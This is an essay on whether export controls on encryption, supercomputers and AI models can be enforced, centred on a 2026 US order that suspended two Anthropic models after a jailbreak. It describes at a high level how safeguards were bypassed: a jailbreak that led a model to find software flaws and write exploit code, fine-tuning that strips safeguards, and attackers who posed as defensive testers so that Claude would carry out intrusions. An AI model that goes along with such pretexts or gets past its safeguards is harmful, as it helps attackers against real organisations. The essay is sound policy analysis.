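People who call a control unenforceable often mean only that it leaks. That is a decisive reason to drop it only if the share of the harm it prevents is near zero, and the graver the harm, the nearer to zero that share has to be. Even someone who thinks a control will probably prevent nothing might reasonably support it. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that it prevents nothing and a one in ten chance that it prevents 10 percent of the harm. The expected share prevented is 1 percent, which is enough if the harm is 1,000.

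This reasoning can justify almost any control if the harm is large enough. With a harm of a billion, the break-even share is 0.0000005 percent, and nobody can estimate a share that precisely. The reasoning also assumes that the control does not increase the harm. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting AI models without offering a supervised alternative pushes users toward channels that nobody monitors. If a control increased the harm by 1 percent, a graver danger would strengthen the case for dropping it.

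The burden of a control may also grow with the danger. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a government trying to keep AI capabilities from spreading would need ever more power over what people may publish and build. They ask supporters of such controls to specify where they would stop. If a tenfold increase in harm led a government to adopt rules that were ten times as burdensome but still prevented only 2 percent of the harm, the benefit would be 20 and the burden 50, for a net value of −30.

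A single figure for the share also does not show whom the control stops. The encryption controls barely affected determined individuals but weakened the products that most people used, which suited an agency reading foreign traffic in bulk. If a few determined people cause nearly all the harm, a control that leaks in the same way will prevent very little of it.

### When one holder is enough

As encryption spread, the NSA lost access to foreign messages only gradually. But some tools could let a single person or group cause a catastrophe.

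Suppose 20 malicious groups want such a tool, and each would cause a catastrophe if it got one. Suppose also that a control reduces each group's chance of getting the tool to 10 percent, independently of the others. The chance that none of them gets it is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 88 percent.

A graver harm can therefore require a much tighter control. To have a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe, the government would have to reduce each group's chance to about 0.5 percent. The number of groups also matters, because with 5 groups instead of 20, the original control would give a 59 percent chance of no catastrophe.

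This is a serious objection to relying on leaky controls, but it does not make them worthless. Without the control, all 20 groups would get the tool and cause 20 catastrophes. With it, the expected number of catastrophes is two. If each would kill 10,000 people, the control reduces expected deaths from 200,000 to 20,000. Where harms add up like this, the control prevents 90 percent of them on average, although it probably will not prevent them all.

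The share falls to 12 percent only if the first catastrophe does all the possible damage, as an attack that destroyed civilization would. Even 12 percent of a harm of 1,000 is about 120, far more than a cost of 5, so the control would be well worth having. But a government that relied on it alone would probably still face disaster.

The assumption that the groups are independent is doubtful for anything people can copy. The National Research Council pointed out that one encryption program taken abroad could be copied without limit. If the first group to get the tool shared it with the rest, there would be an 88 percent chance that all 20 had it. The control would then prevent only 12 percent of the harm, even where each group's harm adds to the total. A criminal gang might keep the tool to itself, but someone who opposed the control on principle and wanted to defeat it would post the tool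 online.

### What delay is worth

A control can be useful even if everyone it targets eventually gets around it. Suppose malicious users would get a tool after one year without a control and after three years with one, and society needs five years to build good defenses. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in each year between when they get the tool and when the defenses are ready. The control reduces the number of dangerous years from four to two, and the chance of at least one catastrophe from 59 percent to 36 percent. If nobody builds the defenses, a catastrophe is almost certain eventually, and the control only delays it.

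Toner, who works on AI policy, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner accepts that some people will try to use AI for massive attacks and that even one could be catastrophic, but opposes trying to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious users indefinitely. The first developer to reach a given capability level may need an enormous amount of computing power, but the amount needed to match it then falls rapidly.

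Toner asks readers to imagine that bomb makers needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The control would become more invasive and less effective.

In the formula, the cost rises while the share of harm prevented falls. Suppose the harm is 1,000 a year. The control prevents 8 percent of it in the first year at a cost of 5, and each year after that, the share halves and the cost doubles. The net value is 75 in the first year, 30 in the second, zero in the third and −30 in the fourth. A government could be right to adopt this control and right to drop it three years later, even if the danger was just as great.

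Toner would use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help operators of power grids and other infrastructure prepare for cyberattacks. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly recommend adaptation alongside limits on the spread of AI. They reason that such limits become less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, and that the limits block good uses as well as bad ones.

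Defenders also have to know what to prepare for. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the success of society's defenses depends on the time between AI companies telling governments about a dangerous capability and malicious users getting it. A company that keeps its discovery secret for a year therefore leaves defenders a year less to prepare, even if the export control works as planned.

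It is uncertain how well governments would use the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested, and says it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience over controls but admit that the US government has a poor record on it, because resilience requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate. Toner is not confident either, and thinks very rapid progress in AI could make the buffer too short to prevent catastrophic attacks.

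The encryption controls gained time too, which the NSA probably used to improve its codebreaking, but they delayed the spread of a defensive technology. Delay is most valuable when the controlled technology helps attackers more than defenders.

### The supercomputer test

While it was arguing about encryption, the US government was deciding which computers companies could export. Weapons designers and codebreakers used supercomputers, but ordinary machines were quickly becoming as powerful as older supercomputers. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study of the problem, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), published by an arms control center at Stanford University. It set out three conditions that all had to hold at once.

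Export controls on supercomputers depended on three conditions. First, there had to be serious national security problems that could not be solved properly without a supercomputer. Second, a country of concern had to have the scientific and military ability to pursue such problems, since a design for an advanced fighter aircraft is of little use to a country that cannot build one. Third, the machines had to have features that made control workable. Without the first two conditions, the policy had no justification, and without the third, "no effective implementation is possible".

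Goodman and colleagues then put numbers on these conditions, measuring computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). They estimated that in mid-1995 nobody could effectively control machines below about 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, because companies sold too many of them through too many channels. One group of weapons research tasks needed at least 7,000 Mtops, and military operations such as detailed weather forecasting and defense against anti-ship missiles needed about 10,000. The government could therefore still set a limit above the range it couldn't control and below what these uses required.

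They expected this gap to close soon. They forecast that the uncontrollable level would reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the minimum needed for either group of uses. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that controls were still viable but much weaker, and that it was getting harder to find uses that strongly met all three conditions.

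*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the computer export policy that Clinton announced in October 1995, but its limits were less objective than they looked. The researchers had only about three months and acknowledged that some errors remained. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported in *Export Controls* that it could not assess the government's reasons for raising the limits again in July 1999, because the government had never clearly defined "uncontrollable". A computer counted as uncontrollable partly because officials judged that stopping its spread would take more effort than it was worth.

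Officials also had more than one reason for relaxing the computer rules. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department defended the policy before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 1998, the day after the White House dropped key recovery for 56-bit encryption. *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998) says the government could not realistically stop well-funded weapons programs from secretly getting computers that performed much below 10,000 Mtops. It also says many workstations had more computing power than the United States had used to develop all the bombs in its nuclear arsenal. Reinsch was arguing both that the controls leaked and that the computers were less dangerous than critics thought. As with encryption, it is hard to tell which argument persuaded the government.

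Encryption clearly met the first two conditions. Hostile governments and terrorists could use it to hide their plans, and using it took far less skill than designing a missile. The third condition is harder to judge. The National Research Council thought that officials could control encryption hardware in much the same way as traditional munitions, but that software was much harder to control.

Free programs such as PGP already gave determined users keys too long for the NSA to break by brute force, so for these users encryption software had no gap like the one Goodman and colleagues had found for supercomputers.

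The weakened browsers were easier to control than personal computers. Dozens of companies made millions of personal computers and anyone could buy one, so they were uncontrollable, and the Commerce Department stopped trying to control the first of them in January 1985. Browsers also had millions of users, but the government only needed to influence how a few companies set up their products. Encryption therefore met the third condition for ordinary users of American software, but not for determined individuals.

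The first two conditions concern the harm in the formula, and the third concerns the share. A graver danger makes the first two easier to meet but does not by itself make control workable. However, Goodman and colleagues thought a control could be worthwhile even if it leaked. They considered it ineffective if its targets could get around it with modest cost and effort, but saw value in making rivals spend more money and wait longer for the same technology.

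None of the three conditions covers the damage a control does, so a control could meet them all and still do more damage than it prevents. Goodman and colleagues considered that damage separately when discussing where to set the limit. If there was a large market for machines just above the uncontrollable level and only a few dangerous uses for them, the government might reasonably give up control of those machines too.

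### How fear changes enforcement

In the first two rows of the table, the harm rises tenfold while the share stays at 2 percent. In practice, the share may rise too, because a government that fears a technology will spend more on enforcement and other people will be more willing to help.

Suppose that tighter enforcement would raise the share of harm prevented from 2 to 10 percent and the cost from 5 to 40. If the harm is 100, the net value falls from −3 to −30. If the harm is 1,000, it rises from 15 to 60. Officials might therefore call controls on the same technology unenforceable in the first case and enforceable in the second, because tighter enforcement is worth paying for only in the second.

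US rules on computer exports changed with the political climate. Under President Ford, the US government let Control Data Corporation sell powerful computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries. Carter and Reagan canceled several sales of high-end machines, partly in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Fear of a common danger also helped win over allies. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main suppliers of supercomputers, agreed to control exports jointly. When they renewed the agreement in 1991, the White House said both governments were concerned that supercomputers could help other countries develop nuclear weapons and missiles. Some foreign buyers had to accept safeguards that could include 24-hour surveillance of the machine. Germany never shared the US government's fear of encryption in this way. But the supercomputer agreement was also easier to reach because there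 were so few suppliers. By 1990 it was under strain as European companies it did not bind prepared to enter the market.

Governments accept harsher measures in an emergency. The National Research Council thought a total embargo on encryption exports to particular countries would be appropriate in wartime, in another acute national emergency or as part of a broad international effort. Judges might also accept harsher measures, since the Ninth Circuit left open the possibility of a prior restraint if publication would cause immediate and irreparable damage. Companies that kept key recovery out of their products might have cooperated more if they had expected the public to blame them for a disaster.

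Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a grave danger leading governments to put great effort into enforcement. Kapoor and Narayanan note that governments have supported treaties, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation to limit their spread. Enforcement could target enriched uranium, which a bomb requires and which is hard to get. More money and more allies will achieve much less if people already have the dangerous thing and can copy it.

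Enforcement also depends on the harm people perceive, which can differ greatly from the actual harm. General alarm does not always produce tighter controls, as Senator Gregg found in 2001, but it can lead governments to spend too much. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, call avoiding overreaction by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure and point out that the public has often accepted a restrained response.

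Support for strict enforcement is likely to be strongest after a disaster. This is a particular problem for a technology that people can copy, because it may already have spread by then. A government that waits for that support may get the budget and allies for a control several years after it could have worked.

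## How enforceable controls on AI models are

A government could restrict the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, the algorithms they use for training, or the weights that training produces. Some developers publish their weights, while others sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep on their own or rented servers. The table compares these possible targets of control with 1990s encryption software on the points that decided how well the encryption controls worked.

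| | Encryption software, 1990s | Closed weights | Published weights | Training algorithms | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making an equivalent | Low: one skilled programmer could do it | Very high for the best models | Nothing, because anyone can download them | Modest for skilled researchers | Extremely high |
| Ease of copying | Trivial | Easy for anyone who gets into the servers | Trivial | Easy: people carry them in their heads | Impossible without a factory |
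| Computing power needed for use | Any personal computer | A lot, which the developer supplies | Anything from a laptop to a rack of servers | A lot, for training | The chips are the computing power |
| Foreign suppliers | 805 products in 35 countries by 1999 | A few, mainly Chinese | Several, mainly Chinese | Many research groups | Very few at the leading edge |
| Developer holds the only copy | No | Usually, with its cloud partners | No | Rarely | Each chip is in one place |

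### Weights, algorithms and chips

Unlike buyers of encryption software, customers of a closed model never get a working copy. They send requests over the internet, and computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company send back answers. The government can therefore cut off access by ordering a handful of companies to stop providing it, which it could never do with PGP.

A closed model is also much harder to rebuild than an encryption program. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what countries without leading AI developers can do for themselves, reports that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, which compounds to a factor of 8 to 43 over three years. It also reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. These barriers protect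 a lead only for a while, because matching a model later costs much less.

Someone could still steal the weights. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) describes a trained model as a file that anyone can transmit in seconds, but the largest models would take longer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would take about three hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A company might notice a transfer that large, though a thief would need only one successful attempt.

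A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of requests and trains another model on the answers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a typical account might not have looked unusual.

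Published weights resemble PGP much more closely. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run smaller ones on ordinary computers. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a user could remove a model's safeguards in minutes by training it on a few dozen examples. The largest models are harder to run. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would fill the memory of more than 40 personal computers with 32 gigabytes each, so most users would have to rent servers. A government could monitor the companies that rent out those servers, a means of control it never had over PGP.

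AI algorithms are about as hard to contain as the mathematics of encryption. They spread through papers and through researchers, many of whom move between countries. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the research group MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. But an algorithm is less useful alone than it was in the 1990s, when a programmer who understood RSA could write a working encryption program in a weekend. A researcher who knows how to train a leading model still needs the chips to do it.

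Chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones, but some are still smuggled. Gomes describes a network, broken up by the Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or roughly 5,000 chips if each cost around $30,000. Foreign developers can also rent chips in a third country. But smuggled chips, unlike smuggled files, cannot be copied.

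People disagree about how much the chip controls have achieved. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that China's models came closer to American ones during three years of tightening restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise concludes that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Yet Gomes cites figures that put the US share of the world's AI supercomputing performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 percent. The controls may have limited how much computing China has without preventing it from making good models. Export controls seem strongest on the machines that make chips. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's new immersion lithography tools, which print circuits on chips, were still not ready for production in October.

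### The January 2025 rule

The Commerce Department first tried to control model weights directly in January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to its Federal Register summary, the rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations during training. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take a little over three years to do that many.

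The rule did not cover published weights. According to the National Law Review, the rule also exempted any closed model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a license, even though it was above the original threshold.

In 1996, Clinton kept controls on encryption even where comparable foreign products existed. The 2025 rule on AI models took nearly the opposite approach, since it would have relaxed automatically as rivals published models trained with more operations. But the number of operations doesn't measure what a model can do. If a foreign developer had used a more efficient method to train and publish an equally capable model, the American one could still have needed a license.

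Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January and announced on 13 May that it planned to rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the department did not specifically address the controls on weights. That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to decide whether the press release announcing the change was itself legally a rule. Companies meanwhile had to guess how much of the old rule still mattered. Because the government gave up the control on weights before learning whether it would work, the decision is better evidence of how the administration saw the rule's burdens than of whether such a control can be enforced.

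### The order of 12 June 2026

Thirteen months later the same administration imposed a much broader restriction on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing security flaws.

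Researchers at Amazon then jailbroke Fable 5, meaning they got around its safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut the models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

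The government did not publish the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Reuters obtained the letter. According to Reuters, as relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

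Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product.

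Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company argued that every developer's safeguards were vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard industry-wide would stop almost all new releases. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law by Congress.

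Competitors quickly released or advertised their own models. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai marketed it as available across borders. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Qwen, which was developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese developer Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

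The American order can have affected only the timing and advertising of the three releases, though Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to it. Competitive models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before Lutnick sent his letter. The releases are therefore good evidence that alternatives already existed, but not that the order created them.

### How the order ended

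On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

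The fix, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests from programmers fixing bugs, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to a less capable model. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Widening this margin makes attacks harder but also interrupts more ordinary work.

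Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. One of the four criteria is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other tools already allow. This criterion applies the old question of foreign availability to a single technique.

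Cody thinks the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. But the government may equally have lifted it because it had got what it wanted. The encryption controls also gave officials a detailed look at what companies were building, and the June order ended with a promise of a much earlier one.

### What eighteen days can show

The order shows that the government can make a closed model unavailable within hours. Anthropic's cloud partners, including Amazon and Google, also offered the models, but nobody had to search for copies abroad or rely on customers to delete them. The encryption controls never gave the government this much power over a product already in use.

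The order to Anthropic was also more poorly targeted than the encryption controls ever were. Export law distinguishes people by nationality, but an AI company mostly knows its customers by their accounts and payment details, so Anthropic could exclude foreigners only by excluding Americans too. If companies built reliable identity checks, a similar order would do less damage, though a foreign intelligence service could probably still use an American's account.

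One harm of the controls was that defenders could no longer use the models for security work. Cody reports that Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 percent of AI companies' technical staff are foreign-born, and say that a ban on foreigners would lock out most of the companies' engineers. That probably overstates the effect, because some foreign-born engineers are American citizens. *Model Panic*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with Graylin and Rosenwasser that the greater harm was to trust, because foreign customers learned that Washington could switch off a product they relied on. This is plausible, but neither source measures how many customers left.

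The harm that the order prevented is harder to find. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it named the models, so the government could have repeated the tests. If the results are right, the order prevented almost none of the harm that this particular jailbreak made possible.

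The government may have feared a larger problem. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that unlocked all of that ability in Fable 5 would have given attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Nobody had found such a jailbreak by the end of June, although Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. TechnoLlama, a technology law blog, complains that the official threshold for acting had become very low. The government published no evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether it was reacting to the smaller problem or trying to prevent a full jailbreak.

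The order lasted 18 days, which was too short to test the factors that decided how the encryption controls ended. It takes longer than that for a large company to replace its software, for a foreign developer to build a new model in response, or for a lawsuit to reach an appeals court. The episode also does not show whether Anthropic could have protected its weights from a determined foreign government for several years.

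### Chinese models as foreign availability

In the 1990s, critics of the export controls counted foreign encryption products. The equivalent measure today is the gap between the best closed models, which are mostly American, and the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese. By late 2026 that gap was a matter of months. Stout quotes skeptical observers who rated Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

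The gap was wider on the abilities that worried the government. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of K3 by the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, published that July.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control in 41 tasks that involved exploiting recent flaws in a browser component | 0 tasks | An average of 20 tasks |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
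| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to find the most the models could do, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. Still, according to Cody, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in one of ten attempts on what appears to be the same network. On that test, a model that anyone could download in late July did about as well as the American model that the government had left alone in June.

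Some researchers have closed part of the gap by using many weaker models together. In April, Anthropic first limited an earlier version of Mythos to Glasswing partners. R Street Institute reports that within weeks two security companies, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software with older open-weight models. Their task was easier because they knew the software contained flaws worth finding. Their success is compatible with K3's failure to gain full control in any of the 41 browser tasks, because finding a flaw is often much easier than building an attack that uses it.

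Chinese models are popular as well as available, unlike most foreign encryption products. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who compare models and prices, so this is weak evidence about the hundreds of millions who just use a chatbot. The governments of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also based national models on Qwen, a Chinese model.

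This supply may depend on the United States more than foreign encryption did. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale and used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If he is right, better security at American companies and tighter chip controls could widen the gap. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3, so distilling it probably explains only part of what K3 can do.

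How enforceable US controls are also depends on the Chinese government. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that it was considering export restrictions, which might cover open-weight models. In the 1990s the US wanted its allies to restrict encryption, and Germany refused. China, a rival, might now restrict AI models for its own reasons. Even then, the weights that Chinese companies have already published would stay in circulation.

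### Whether weights are speech

It is unclear whether the First Amendment protects model weights, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). The judges in the Bernstein case protected source code but did not rule on object code, and weights look more like object code. No one learns what a model does by reading its trillions of numbers, even if scientists publish weights so that others can study and modify them.

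Vagle thinks any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. The June order would have done badly under the Bernstein standards, because it came in an unpublished letter and Commerce had wide discretion. But the order restricted the use of a service, and Anthropic was not trying to publish its weights, so the company had a weaker claim to be a speaker than Bernstein did.

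Published weights have other legal protections. Stout notes that freely published software generally falls outside the export regulations, and that the main emergency sanctions law exempts "informational materials". Courts used that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. So the government could lose a case about a downloadable model even if no judge decides whether weights are speech.

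### Two readings of the encryption precedent

Many people who invoke the 1990s conclude that model weights will spread despite export controls, just as encryption code did. An article from ISACA, an association for information security and audit professionals, compares the reaction to today's leading models with the reaction to PGP and says that export controls cannot work on mathematics. Cody agrees, writing that the Clinton administration moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996 because it had become clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. Gomes draws a similar conclusion from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that worked under severe chip restrictions and in January 2025 published a model it said rivaled the leading closed ones. Gomes doubts that any single country can now contain the spread of open weights.

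This argument is convincing for published weights. It explains the history less well, because the 1996 transfer left strict limits in place and companies kept shipping weakened browsers for more than three years. It also depends on treating a trained model as mathematics, although only the developer and a few partners have the weights of a closed model.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. An August 2026 article in Just Security makes a limited version of this case for controls on chipmaking equipment, arguing that they still impose real costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Stout opposes controls on both chips and weights but would have AI companies police access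 to their models, because they can see suspicious accounts and patterns of requests long before a regulator can.

The 40-bit browser supports this second view, but someone planning a cyberattack is more like a determined PGP user than an ordinary browser user. A control on AI can stop such people only if they have no good alternative to the closed model. That was true in July 2026 for the hardest tasks in the browser test, but not for the simple flaws in Amazon's report.

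The value of controlling a closed model therefore depends heavily on how long open-weight models take to catch up and whether defenders use that time to fix flaws, as Glasswing was meant to let them do.

Reinsch, the former Commerce official, finds neither side persuasive. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists encryption among the technologies where strict American rules encouraged foreign alternatives, and he sees the same risk for AI. But he thinks leaks matter more now because the United States has a capable rival close behind it. He doubts that technical safeguards will ever be a permanent fix and recommends innovating faster.

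### Whether the danger makes AI different

Reinsch also says that unregulated access to AI is clearly dangerous, whether or not AI threatens humanity's existence. The best argument for treating AI differently from encryption is that a model can teach people how to do harm, while encryption hid the plans of people who already knew how. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the June order, concede that a model like Mythos could give an attacker real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

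Cyberattacks provide the most concrete evidence in this debate. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing and had it carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organizations. Claude found flaws, stole passwords and sorted the stolen data, and people stepped in only for a few decisions. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, for about £65 per attempt. The best models eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress.

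The same campaign shows the advantage of a closed model. The attackers got access by lying, so a nationality rule might not have kept them out, but Anthropic detected them because it could see what its model was doing. It could not have seen this if they had downloaded the weights and run the model on their own computers.

None of this yet amounts to a catastrophe. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude invented some of its results, so the attackers had to check its work. The British center also found that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect. The exceptional danger is therefore still mostly a forecast, though one based on rapid improvement. A greater danger would justify accepting a control that is easier to evade, but it would not make published weights any easier to recall.

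Controls also withhold the same skill from defenders. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control software for breaking into computers. Cody recalls that the definitions also covered the tools security testers use, and that Commerce withdrew its proposed rule after they objected. Attack and defense are even harder to separate with AI models, because defenders make the same request every day that led to the June order, which was to read some code and find its flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which organizations can fix without access to the most advanced models.
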